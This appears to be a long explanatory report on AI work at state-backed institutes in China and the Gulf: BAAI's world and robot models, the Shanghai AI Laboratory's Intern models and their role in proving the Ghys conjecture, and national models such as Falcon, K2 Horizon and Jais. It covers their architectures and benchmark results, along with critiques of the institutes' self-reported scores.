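Given a caption, the trained network predicts image tokens, which the tokenizer converts into pixels. It can also describe a picture or continue a video from its opening frames. The longest sequence holds about 128 frames at the training resolution, or roughly five seconds of ordinary film.

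BAAI's researchers tested Emu3 on 100 prompts, and three people judged each result. The judges preferred it to the open image generator SDXL and rated it about equal to OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Nature published the work in January 2026, and Wang saw this as academic approval of BAAI's approach. The paper supports the narrower claim that one network trained to predict tokens can match several specialised ones.

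*Emu3.5* (2025) scaled the method up to 34.1 billion parameters and about 13 trillion tokens. Most of the data consisted of frames from 63 million internet videos, about 790 years of footage, interleaved with transcripts of the speech. Predicting an image one token at a time is slow, so the team adapted the finished model to predict an image's tokens in parallel, which was about twenty times faster. In the team's own tests in October 2025, Emu3.5 was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at making and editing pictures and better at producing mixed sequences of pictures and text.

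The team called Emu a world model, but its training data limit what it could learn about physics. The developers kept an average of 0.27 frames per second of video, or about one every four seconds, while a cup falls from a table in less than half a second. A model can learn the steps of a recipe or the layout of a house from such sequences, but the frames rarely capture the fall itself and do not show which movement caused what. Wang acknowledges the gap and says that Emu combined text, images and video but left out sound and action.

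### Adding action: Physis and RoboBrain

Physis is BAAI's attempt to close that gap. Beijing Daily's *“北京队”推动AI迈向“物理觉醒”* (2026) lists four abilities Wang requires of it: obeying physical laws, linking actions to their effects, staying consistent over long periods and working across many settings. In one demonstration, a clock moves out of view and shows the right time when it returns. Wang called v0.1 "very early" and compared the state of the field to deep learning in 2012.

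On 24 November 2026 BAAI presented a preview of version 1.0. The model has only about 2 billion parameters and learned from 1.2 million hours of recorded experience, according to Zhou (2026) in *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系*. It can drive a robot hand with 20 independent movements, according to 网易智能's *智源推出REAL物理AI开放创新平台* (2026), which also repeats BAAI's claim that the model is already in use in industry and chip-making. BAAI also says the model came first on 11 measures among the models compared. The model may still have had far too little training data. Yao Maoqing, an executive at the robot maker AgiBot, estimated in Beijing News's *智元姚卯青* (2026) that advanced physical common sense could take on the order of 100 million hours of real-world data, about eighty times as much.

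RoboBrain is a series of models for robots. The first version (Ji, Tan and colleagues, *RoboBrain*, 2025) breaks an instruction into steps, finds the part of an object to hold and predicts the path of the movement. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) adds depth and estimates of how far a task has progressed. When told to water a row of flowers with the can 1 to 5 centimetres above each one, it outputs an ordered list of points (*u*, *v*, *d*). The first two numbers locate a point in the camera image and the third gives its distance from the camera, so software that knows the camera's properties can convert the list into a three-dimensional path.

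To measure progress, the model compares two moments in a task and estimates how much of the remaining work the robot did between them. Going from half finished to three-quarters finished counts as +0.5, because half of what remained is now done. Slipping back from a half to a quarter counts as −0.5. A robot can use these estimates as rewards while it learns by trial and error, but it may then reach unusual situations that the model wrongly scores as success. To guard against this, the system estimates progress once from the start and once from the goal, and gives the new estimate little weight when the two disagree.

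BAAI produced all the comparisons below, though in January it copied some scores from other developers' reports.

| Date | Test | Specialised model | General models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Average of five tests of spatial reasoning in images | RoboBrain 2.5: 75.82 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 66.14; GPT-5.2: 49.33 |
| January 2026 | Tracing a complete path in three dimensions (TraceSpatial) | RoboBrain 2.5: 44 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 7; GPT-5.2: 0 |
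| January 2026 | Estimating real distances (Q-Spatial) | RoboBrain 2.5: 73.53 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 81.37; GPT-5.2: 69.16 |
| November 2026 | Embodied reasoning, 13,262 questions from 27 public benchmarks | RynnBrain 1.1: 49.5 | Gemini 4 Argon: 75 |

In January, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters beat much larger general models on most tests of the skills it had been trained for. The November test was broader, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, but this time closed general models took the top three places. The highest-ranked specialised model in Zhou's account came 18th of 30.

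### Is the field moving from language to the physical world?

Wang summarized the academy's thesis when it published its trends report in January 2026, saying that AI was moving "from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world" (Zhang, 2026, *China's BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*). He argues that most human work takes place in the physical world, and that a language-centred model learns the world as people describe it without understanding the physical consequences. Investors seem persuaded. Funding for physical AI reached $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights cited by Science and Technology Daily.

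The most serious objection, which robotics executives debated in Beijing in October, is that general models may make specialised ones unnecessary, and the November test supports it. In Jiemian News's *对话智源研究院王仲远* (2026), an interviewer asked Wang whether GPT-6 Astra was physical AI's equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He said not yet, but granted that his staff had noticed its marked progress on embodied tasks the day it came out, and that Anthropic's Fable had also improved. He said these models are strong at spatial reasoning and planning but can take minutes or tens of minutes over a task, at great expense. He added that a factory robot that depends on a distant data centre could make a mistake whenever the network faltered, and that he had not yet seen Astra used on any production line.

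This is a good answer about factories in late 2026, but it gives up much of the original thesis. In June the objection to language-centred models was that they did not understand physical consequences. By November it was mostly that they were slow and expensive, which developers are usually good at fixing. Wang's reply also weakens the case for specialised models, because he says that a robot model scoring 90% on a leaderboard may manage 10% on a real site.

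BAAI's tests give him some better evidence. The models averaged 83.8 on scientific understanding but only 37.8 on short-term memory, and their weaknesses were mostly in handling things that move and change. A working world model should help there. But *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that an internal model of the world is necessary but not sufficient for physical understanding, since a system may predict a collision correctly and still be unable to state the law behind it. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor whose company builds world models, expects the two approaches to merge, which fits the results so far better than one replacing the other.

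### A supplier of tools and people

BAAI has probably influenced Chinese AI most through the people who worked there. The 2020 team included Tang Jie of Zhipu; Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI; and Liu Zhiyuan, who co-founded ModelBest. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, presents their companies as products of that experience. This oversimplifies the history of Zhipu, which Tang and his Tsinghua colleagues had already started in 2019, but it fits Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model is now far larger than anything BAAI trains.

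The academy also incubates companies directly, among them the robot maker Galbot, and the boundary between its work and theirs can be hard to see. BAAI presents Physis-v0.1 as its own model, while Science and Technology Daily credits its release to Inverse Matrix, a start-up then four months old. One of the firm's founders, the 22-year-old Chen Boyuan, also runs BAAI's world-model centre. Both accounts may be right, but a public institute and a private firm with outside investors are claiming the same model.

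BAAI releases much of its work for free. In a press release carried by Barchart (2026), it reports more than 200 open models and over a billion downloads. The most popular are probably small tools such as its BGE models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare meanings. Its training software, FlagScale, runs on chips from different manufacturers, which has mattered more since the US government put the academy on its trade blacklist in 2025. The RoboBrain team trained the same model on 512 Nvidia chips and on 1,024 chips from the Chinese firm Moore Threads, and the two versions had the same average score on the spatial tests.

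BAAI's newest service is testing. Its REAL platform, launched in November, includes four practical challenges set with the delivery company SF Express, the carmaker Geely and the appliance makers Haier and TCL, such as sorting and washing clothes. In Beijing Business Today's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026), Wang said in June that existing tests focused too much on video generation. Yet BAAI's first world-model leaderboard covers 16 models that are mainly video generators. The academy also criticised other benchmark builders for acting as both referee and player, but it has the same conflict of interest because it builds robot models and incubated Galbot.

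BAAI no longer trains frontier models in the usual sense. RoboBrain 2.5 uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and its developers generated part of the training data with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. BAAI does not seem to want to return to training frontier models. Wang said that once its multimodal method worked, the academy left the rest to industry and turned to world models. It still trains original models in that field, where it competes with Nvidia and Google DeepMind, which released Genie 4 in October 2026. Physis is small compared with a language model, but a robot needs quick answers, so size is a poor guide to its standing. Independent tests would be a better guide, but so far most of the published scores for Physis come from BAAI.

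## General models for science: the Shanghai AI Laboratory and China's regional laboratories

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city government's backing and still trains large general-purpose models, which BAAI has left to industry. It calls them Intern, in Chinese *shusheng* (书生), an old word for a scholar. Its director, Zhou Bowen, worked on AI at IBM and the retailer JD.com and is also a professor at Tsinghua University. In July 2026 he told the Shanghai news site The Paper that a *shusheng* was an all-rounder who played music and painted as well as studying the classics for exams. He wants the models to be all-rounders too, and expects them to show it in science.

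### Expert in one thing first

Zhou's route to general AI begins with a lopsided machine. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, defined a "specialized generalist" as an AI that does at least one task better than 90% of skilled adults and does almost everything else at least as well as an unskilled person. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was expert but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2024 was broad but shallow. Using Google DeepMind's levels of AGI as a scale, they laid out four stages:

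1. The system is an expert in one field and at least an unskilled beginner in the rest.
2. It is competent at about 20% of the typical tasks of daily life and work, and its general ability matches that of the median skilled adult.
3. It handles about 90% of tasks at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults.
4. It reaches that level across nearly all non-physical tasks, which DeepMind calls "Expert AGI".

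The case for this order is partly economic. A model that is mediocre at everything has few valuable uses, whereas people will rely on one that is excellent in a single valuable field, and their use produces data and feedback that improve it. The second stage is the weakest part of the argument. Zhang and colleagues take the 20% from the 80/20 rule and suppose that a fifth of skills would cover nearly 80% of situations, but they offer no measurements to support this.

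They also argued that scaling made models broader much faster than it made them deeper, especially in reasoning, which was a fair claim in mid-2024. General models have since become very good at mathematics and programming, largely because companies trained them heavily on tasks with checkable answers. This development undercuts the claim that depth lags behind, but it is also close to what Zhou had recommended.

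By February 2026 the laboratory was using the word "specializable" for a general model that can become expert in many fields through training in each. In the release announcement for Intern-S1-Pro, *Towards AI4S 2.0*, Zhou called this a feasible path to AGI and named the main difficulties. Training an expert takes large amounts of frequent, easily obtained feedback. The model must also keep learning, explore independently and find several solutions to the same problem. Its designers have to build in the laws of the physical world and balance many different abilities during training.

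### Research as "the next coding"

Feedback is the difficulty Zhou talks about most. A model can test a program it has written immediately, but a chemist may wait weeks for a result, and failed attempts seldom reach a journal. Even peer review is unreliable. In a September 2026 speech, published as *“AGI4S六问”之再思考*, Zhou pointed out that AI conferences have rejected papers that won a best-paper award at the next conference. He wants research to become "the next coding", with AI systems planning experiments, running them in automated laboratories and learning from the results.

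In July he gave National Business Daily figures on how far off this was. The laboratory had worked with 100 scientists in ten fields to test AI on research, and most of the best models scored below 50. On another test, NatureBench, even the best model could not reproduce a Nature-level paper when given all its references and data. Models completed about 3% of real research tasks from start to finish, a rate that had barely changed in more than a year. He has an interest in these figures because they support his strategy, but they are a useful corrective to coding leaderboards.

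The laboratory's solution is Duanyan, a platform it launched that month as the main product of its "AGI4S Everest plan". Duanyan connects hypotheses, simulations and physical experiments, and records failures and corrections as training data. Zhou's main example is a project with Wuhan University on making chemicals with electricity, with almost two million possible combinations of process conditions. He said the platform cut development time from 5–10 years to 1–2 years.

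"AGI4S" stands for "AGI for Science", but Zhou said in September that the term refers to a partnership in which AI and science improve each other, and does not presuppose AGI. He expects AI to need two or three more leaps in ability before it can properly help scientists at the frontier. The laboratory's claim to be pursuing general AI therefore rests more on the specializable generalist than on this slogan.

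### A trillion parameters, 22 billion at a time

On 4 February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, an open-weight model that was its largest attempt at such a generalist. The technical report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), argues that every science has its own notation and ways of reasoning, so a model that covers many of them needs more capacity, much as a translation system needs more parameters to handle more languages.

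A mixture of experts is a way to add capacity without adding much computation. In each layer of an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same large block of parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the block with many smaller networks, the "experts", and runs only a few of them:

1. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *x*.
2. A small network called the router gives every expert a score for this token and converts the scores into probabilities *p*ᵢ.
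3. The router picks eight experts.
4. Each of the eight, *E*ᵢ, processes *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

*y* = Σ *p̃*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *p̃*ᵢ is an expert's probability divided by the total for the chosen eight, so that the weights add up to one.

Intern-S1-Pro has 512 experts and about a trillion parameters. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern Large Models* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 917 billion. The model uses only about 22 billion parameters, roughly 2%, to process each token, so it needs about as much computation per token as a 22-billion-parameter model. The computers running it must still hold the whole model in memory.

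The word "expert" misleads people because no one assigns the model's experts a subject, and the router chooses among them again for every token. One sentence about a protein may use dozens of them. Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) inaccurately compared the design to 512 top specialists from various fields, of whom the best eight take on each scientific problem.

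When the router chooses experts freely, the most frequently chosen experts overload the chips that hold them while other chips sit idle. The developers therefore divided the experts into eight groups, one for each set of chips, and made the router take the best expert from each group. Every chip then gets the same amount of work. However, the router cannot use a group's second-best expert even when it scores higher than another group's best.

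The laboratory built the trillion-parameter model by copying experts from its previous model, *Intern-S1* (2025), whose language part came from Alibaba's Qwen3, until it had four times as many. A smaller trial model slightly outperformed its original after 2,000 training steps when every group started with copies of the most-used old experts, but lost more than 20 points when the groups started with different ranks of expert. The developers then trained the enlarged model on 6 trillion more tokens, including about 270 billion tokens of captions for figures from scientific documents. They gave scientific and general training data different opening instructions to keep the two from interfering with each other.

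### How good was it?

The laboratory measured the scores below with its own testing software. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The two American models were about two months old when Intern-S1-Pro came out.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner (149 tasks across the sciences) | 55.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instruction (DNA, RNA and proteins) | 52.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
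| MatBench (properties of materials) | 72.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 63.3 | 55.4 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 86.6 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | 74.3 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| τ²-Bench (agents in simulated customer support) | 80.9 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 85.4 |

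Intern-S1-Pro came first on six of the nine science tests, and Gemini 3 Pro on the other three. The largest margins probably overstate Intern-S1-Pro's lead. Several people who built SciReasoner also worked on the model, and it had trained on the Biology-Instruction data, which gives it an advantage over rivals that may never have seen those formats. The laboratory also ran most of the science tests without extended step-by-step reasoning and does not say whether the other models ran the same way. MatBench comes from outside the laboratory, so it is better evidence that the model leads in some specialised work.

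It was close behind the frontier in general ability. It trailed GPT-5.2 by 13 points in programming, and Kimi K2.5, another open Chinese model, beat it in programming, mathematics and general knowledge.

The best evidence for Zhou's idea comes from biology, where the laboratory compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised model trained on the same underlying data. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 across 21 tasks, compared with 39.24 for the specialised model, and scored higher on 17 of them. Two tasks, predicting protein fluorescence and enzyme function, account for nearly half of the total gain. Intern-S1-Pro was also far larger, and the laboratory had rewritten its training data in more fluent prose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. It does show that a general model can learn well from specialist training, which is what "specializable" requires.

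### Smaller successors

The laboratory's next models were smaller. On 15 May 2026 it released Intern-S2-Preview, with 35 billion parameters, and presented it as comparable to trillion-parameter models on scientific tasks, according to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*. If that is right, the laboratory's argument that spring for large models was too strong. A version with 397 billion parameters followed in August, and by late September the laboratory had also posted one without the "preview" label.

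*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) contains the most literal version of the specializable generalist so far. The developers freeze the 397-billion-parameter model and train a separate module of 4 billion parameters, a "memory", on one field. Both predict the next token, and a small router mixes their predictions:

*p* = (1 − λ) · *p*(general model) + λ · *p*(memory)

The router sets λ between 0 and 1 for each token. Training encourages a high λ on text from the specialist field and a low λ elsewhere, so the general model keeps its other skills. Attaching the biology memory raised the average score on the biology test from 56.92 to 60.32. This is a modest gain in one field, but the method would let a university add its own speciality without retraining the large model.

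In September another model, Atria Dawn Preview, appeared on the laboratory's Hugging Face account. Its contact addresses are at Fudan University in Shanghai, so the laboratory's role is unclear. *Atria Dawn* (2026) is subtitled "The Dawn of Agentic Superintelligence", though its text is more restrained. The developers started from a 744-billion-parameter model by Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, and trained it to work as an agent for research and engineering. It had the highest score of the models compared on five of 16 tests, including one on computer security. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, it scored 59.6, against 61.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month.

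The developers also studied their own work, using 769 task records from 56 people. Participants judged that about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks would have been infeasible without AI. Agents often proposed methods and revised work, while people made most of the final decisions.

### A proof with two mathematicians

The strongest outside evidence about the Intern models comes from mathematics. In 2025 the organisers of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad let three Chinese models sit the competition with the same time limit and marking standard as the students. Phoenix Technology reported that Intern-S1 scored 102, above the gold-medal threshold of 78.

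In October 2026 the laboratory announced a proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture. The conjecture concerns Anosov systems, which at every point stretch space in some directions and squeeze it in others, so that neighbouring points soon move apart. In 1995 the French mathematician Étienne Ghys proposed that every Anosov system that preserves the complex-number structure of a closed space is equivalent to a simple algebraic map. If true, this would give a simple classification of these chaotic systems.

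The business news outlet Yicai described how the work was done. Xu Disheng, a mathematician at Great Bay University in southern China, had already tried the problem with the Fields medallist Artur Avila. He began working with the laboratory in early 2026, advising it on training material and tests. In late July he gave Intern-S2 the conjecture, and its first attempt ran to 400 pages. Xu brought in his former student Zhang Jiesong, who had been stuck on a few key points for years. The model produced ideas from differential geometry that Zhang did not know well, along with some dead ends. The two picked out what was promising and had the model continue from there. Over seven rounds, its map of linked sub-problems grew from 15 to 389.

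A team at Peking University then translated all four main theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, this took about five days and 550,000 lines of code, with up to 100 AI agents working at once. The proof is correct, and the model contributed substantially to it.

China Science Daily added that a Peking University professor, Xie Junyi, had earlier tried the problem with GPT-6 and found no proof. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because two specialists guided Intern-S2 for weeks, but the Ghys proof does show that a state laboratory's open model can do research mathematics with expert help. OpenAI's results from the same months suggest that its models were stronger. In September it announced that one of them had taken 88 hours to produce a proof for the existence and smoothness problem of the Navier–Stokes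 equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which counts the problem among its seven Millennium problems, had not yet confirmed the proof when Zhou spoke that month. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model.

### Peng Cheng, Zhejiang and Zhongguancun

Other rich regions also founded laboratories. A 2023 article in The Diplomat raised the question of whether the Chinese state would merge these laboratories into one national system as general AI matured. So far the largest have kept different specialities, and none of those described below has general AI as its defining mission.

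Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, founded in 2018 and led by the computer scientist Gao Wen, works mainly on communications, cyberspace and computing networks. It is important for AI because of its Cloud Brain computers, built with Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2021 Peng Cheng and Huawei used one of them to train PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, showing early on that Chinese chips could handle training on that scale. Peng Cheng later built its own general-purpose models under the name Pengcheng Mind, and it meets the definition of a state institute pursuing general AI only because it builds such models.

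The provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. The lab works on "intelligent computing", meaning new kinds of computers and their use in science. It has worked with the university to build brain-like computers from spiking chips, and it has developed GeoGPT, a language model for the earth sciences. In May 2025 the lab and its partners launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing network, so that AI can process data in orbit and less has to be sent to the ground. Its science models resemble Shanghai's, but the lab presents them as research tools and makes no comparable claim about a path to AGI.

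The newest of these institutions are in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence work as a pair under Liu Tie-Yan, who previously led research on AI for science at Microsoft in Asia. They mainly train doctoral students, jointly with universities, through projects in basic AI, AI for science and industrial uses. General AI is at most one of the subjects these students study. Zhongguancun Laboratory is a separate body that concentrates on cybersecurity.

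## National models in the Gulf states

The Gulf states have no equivalent of Alibaba, the Chinese company whose Qwen3 the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds on. Most of the strong models that Arabic speakers can use come from American and Chinese companies, and governments in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha have decided to pay for models of their own.

A national model is a general-purpose model that a state pays for so that the country has one of its own, often in its own languages. The term describes who paid for a model and why, not how it compares with rival models, as "frontier" does, or with people, as "general AI" does. A national model can therefore serve a country's schools and ministries well while trailing the best models by a year.

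A country's ownership of such a model is a matter of degree. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a demanding definition by Cellucci and Singh, under which a state must control the training data, the model, the computers, and the prompts and answers that pass through them. Few governments could meet this definition, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats independence as a continuum instead. Suppliers also have an interest in calling models "sovereign". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that Nvidia, which sells the chips, uses the label for its own fine-tuned multilingual models and tells countries that they need AI to codify their culture and history.

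### Does a national model count as a step towards general AI?

Building a general-purpose model counts as pursuing general AI only if the leading companies are right that such models lead to it. Even if they are, a government can stop short of general AI once its model writes good Arabic and runs on computers the government trusts. The case for counting a team is weakest when it adds Arabic to a model from Meta or Google, since that model already had nearly all of its general ability. It seems fairest to count the institutes that train their own general models and to treat those that only adapt existing models as borderline.

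The institutes describe their models mostly in terms of the nation and its language. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2026) announced its latest models as "frontier-grade AI systems that are developed by national institutions". Its president, Eric Xing, called the Emirates "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". The announcement does not mention general AI. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), in *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), presented its new models as a sign that the country was becoming a global AI builder. In *ALLaM* (2024), the model's Saudi developers, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, said their purpose was to support Arabic language technology.

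Xing has been more ambitious as a researcher. In a 2025 critique of other people's world models, he and three co-authors proposed their own design and looked ahead to a physical, agentic and nested (PAN) AGI system. MBZUAI therefore has the clearest claim of the Gulf institutes to be pursuing general AI, though the claim is based on its world-model research, not its national models.

### Falcon, from 2023 to 2026

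The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of a council of the Abu Dhabi government. It works in ten fields, including AI, cryptography, robotics and quantum technology. Its Falcon models made it known abroad. In May 2023 it released Falcon 40B, which has 40 billion parameters, under a licence that required successful commercial users to pay royalties, but it dropped the royalties within days. Falcon 180B followed that September and was then the largest openly available language model. It was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text.

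For a short time, TII, a state institute in Abu Dhabi, arguably had the best open model in the world. Meta, Mistral and Chinese companies soon released stronger ones, and TII turned to smaller models that are cheap to run. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that doesn't use attention, the central mechanism in nearly every other language model. In 2025 TII combined attention with Mamba in the Falcon-H1 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters.

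The 2026 releases are variations on that design. In January TII published three Arabic models, described in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), and Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* reports that it scored 88.1% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and beat larger models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia. Those are TII's figures, and the problems had been public for almost two years. In October the newspaper Al Bayan reported three more models, including Falcon Emirati, which Alsuwaidi's *Falcon-Emirati* (2026) describes as trained on the local dialect and culture.

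### Two kinds of memory in one layer

Falcon-H1 is TII's most interesting technical choice. It concerns how a language model uses what it has already read.

In ordinary attention, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers for every token it reads, a key and a value. The key works like a label and the value holds the content. When the model reaches token *t*, the layer compares that token with all the stored keys, turns the results into weights *α*ₜᵢ, and outputs a weighted sum of the values:

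*y*ₜ = Σᵢ *α*ₜᵢ · *v*ᵢ

This gives the model exact recall of earlier text, such as a phone number on the first page. But the store grows with every token, and so does the work of searching it. The 7-billion-parameter model in MBZUAI's K2 Horizon series, which uses attention throughout, has 36 layers. For each token, every layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each, for a total of 73,728 numbers. At the model's maximum length of about 524,000 tokens, and with two bytes per number, the store takes up 77 gigabytes, compared with 18 for the model's parameters.

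A state-space model such as Mamba replaces the growing store with a summary of fixed size, the state *h*ₜ, and updates it at each token:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ · *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ · *h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new token, *A* sets how much of the old summary remains, *B* sets how much of the new token is added, and *C* reads the output from the summary. If *A* is 0.9, a detail keeps about a third of its strength after ten tokens. If *A* is 0.99, it takes a hundred tokens to fade that far. Mamba computes these quantities from each token, so the network can learn to keep a name and discard a filler word. The computation and memory needed per token stay the same however long the text becomes, but the summary can lose details, such as a phone number.

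Each layer of Falcon-H1 feeds the same input to an attention branch and a Mamba-2 state-space branch in parallel, then combines their outputs. The attention branch can look up exact details while the state-space branch keeps track of the gist, so the designers can make the attention branch smaller. Using half as many sets of keys and values, for instance, would halve the store that grows with the length of the text, while the state-space branch would add a small state of fixed size.

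Falcon-H1's design shrinks the store that grows with the text but does not eliminate it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 instead alternates the two kinds of layer. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares a small model of each type. The Qwen model has full attention, and therefore a growing store, in only 6 of its 24 layers, while Falcon-H1 has them in all 36. TII's choice is more cautious because every layer keeps exact recall.

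The parallel branches also allow faster text generation. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes a method that switches off the attention branch and uses the rest of the model to draft the next few tokens with less compute. The full model can then check the draft in a single pass and keep the tokens it agrees with. The time saved depends on how often the draft is right. TII reports speeds of up to 1,500 tokens per second on one chip for Falcon-H1R, but this figure is hard to interpret without the length of the texts and the number of users being served.

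### MBZUAI and the K2 models

MBZUAI opened as a graduate university for AI, and Xing came from Carnegie Mellon University to lead it. In May 2025 it set up the Institute of Foundation Models, which has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The institute's main model series is K2, which is unrelated to the Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

K2 grew out of LLM360, a project that publishes everything about a model instead of only its parameters. The first K2 had 65 billion parameters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the model took about 35% less computation to train than Meta's Llama 2 70B and did better in mathematics and programming. A second version, described in *K2-V2* (2025), followed in December, and the institute built a reasoning model, K2 Think V2, on top of it.

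On 3 September 2026 the institute released six models at once under the name K2 Horizon, from 0.9 billion parameters, small enough for a watch, to 375 billion. The largest is a mixture of experts like Shanghai's Intern-S1-Pro and uses about 23 billion parameters for each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report, describes how the developers made it:

1. They trained the network from random parameters on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, science and other languages. The mid-sized models saw about 22 trillion.
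2. They trained it further on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens and lengthened the text it could take in from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.
3. They made five copies and trained each by trial and error in one area: search, office work, using tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, which included declining to answer.
4. They merged the parameters of the five copies into one model. This took a few minutes and kept most of what each copy had gained.
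5. They tested the result and trained it on examples of the things it still did badly.

The 36-billion-parameter model has a more original feature that extends the mixture-of-experts idea to attention. Normally, one set of parameters produces all the values *v*ᵢ in the attention formula above. This model instead selects 4 of 64 alternative sets for each token. Its makers found that it nearly matched their ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data, while using a seventh as many parameters per token.

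MBZUAI said at the launch that every model came with its training data. A day later Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found no problems with the licence, but the promised data was still missing. The November report lists 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 saved versions from different points in training. Outsiders can use these to check whether test questions leaked into the training text, or when in training an ability appeared. Hardly any other models of this size allow these checks. MBZUAI also said at the launch that a new method of writing several tokens at once made the models roughly three times faster, but the report gives a figure of up to 2.2 times.

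### How close K2 Horizon is to the frontier

The institute compared its largest model with four open-weight models from about the same time. Its model scored highest on a test of using software tools, with 65.3, and on a test of understanding a codebase, with 48.4. Its developers say the main gap is in expert-level science.

Outside scores are less favorable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reported that the model scored 47 on launch day, 30 points above the previous K2 model. Two weeks before that launch, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, had scored 52, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, one of the four rivals in the institute's own comparison, stood at 53 (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026).

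Artificial Analysis has since revised its index more than once, which lowered scores and made them hard to compare across versions. In late October, its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gave the model 31, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models. Moonshot's new model scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and 46 on version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. K2 Horizon is well above the average open model but well below the best ones, so "frontier-grade" is generous. Still, most governments have got less for their money, and no comparable model comes with its full training data.

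### PAN, a world model driven by words

PAN takes the current state of a scene and an action written in ordinary language, such as "turn left at the junction". It predicts a compressed summary of what comes next, and a second network turns the summary into video. Repeating this produces a long simulation that a user or another AI can steer one step at a time.

BAAI's Emu also combines language and video, but it predicts image tokens directly, while PAN separates predicting what happens from rendering it as video. Xing and his co-authors argue for keeping the rendering step in training. Without it, they say, a model that only has to predict its own summaries can succeed by making them empty, but having to reproduce the video forces it to keep the information. This approach spends more computation on visual detail. PAN also relies more on foreign models than K2 does, because its developers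 started both of its networks from Alibaba models.

### Arabic and the trouble with testing it

About a quarter of the text used to design K2 Horizon's vocabulary was Arabic, but K2 Horizon is not an Arabic model. MBZUAI's Arabic series is Jais, which it develops with the American chip company Cerebras and the firm Inception42. The newest version, *Jais 3* (2026), starts from the six finished K2 Horizon models and continues their training on Arabic.

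Good Arabic training text is scarce. Most Arabic on the web is news, religious or classical prose, while people speak dialects that differ from written Arabic and often type them in Latin letters. Natural Arabic web text and literature made up only about 19% of the extra training mixture. Translated and machine-written Arabic made up about 38%, and a little under half of that was in Latin letters. The developers also replayed some of K2 Horizon's own training data so that the new training would not erase what the models had already learned. By their measure, the average Arabic score rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on model size, and the largest model became competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

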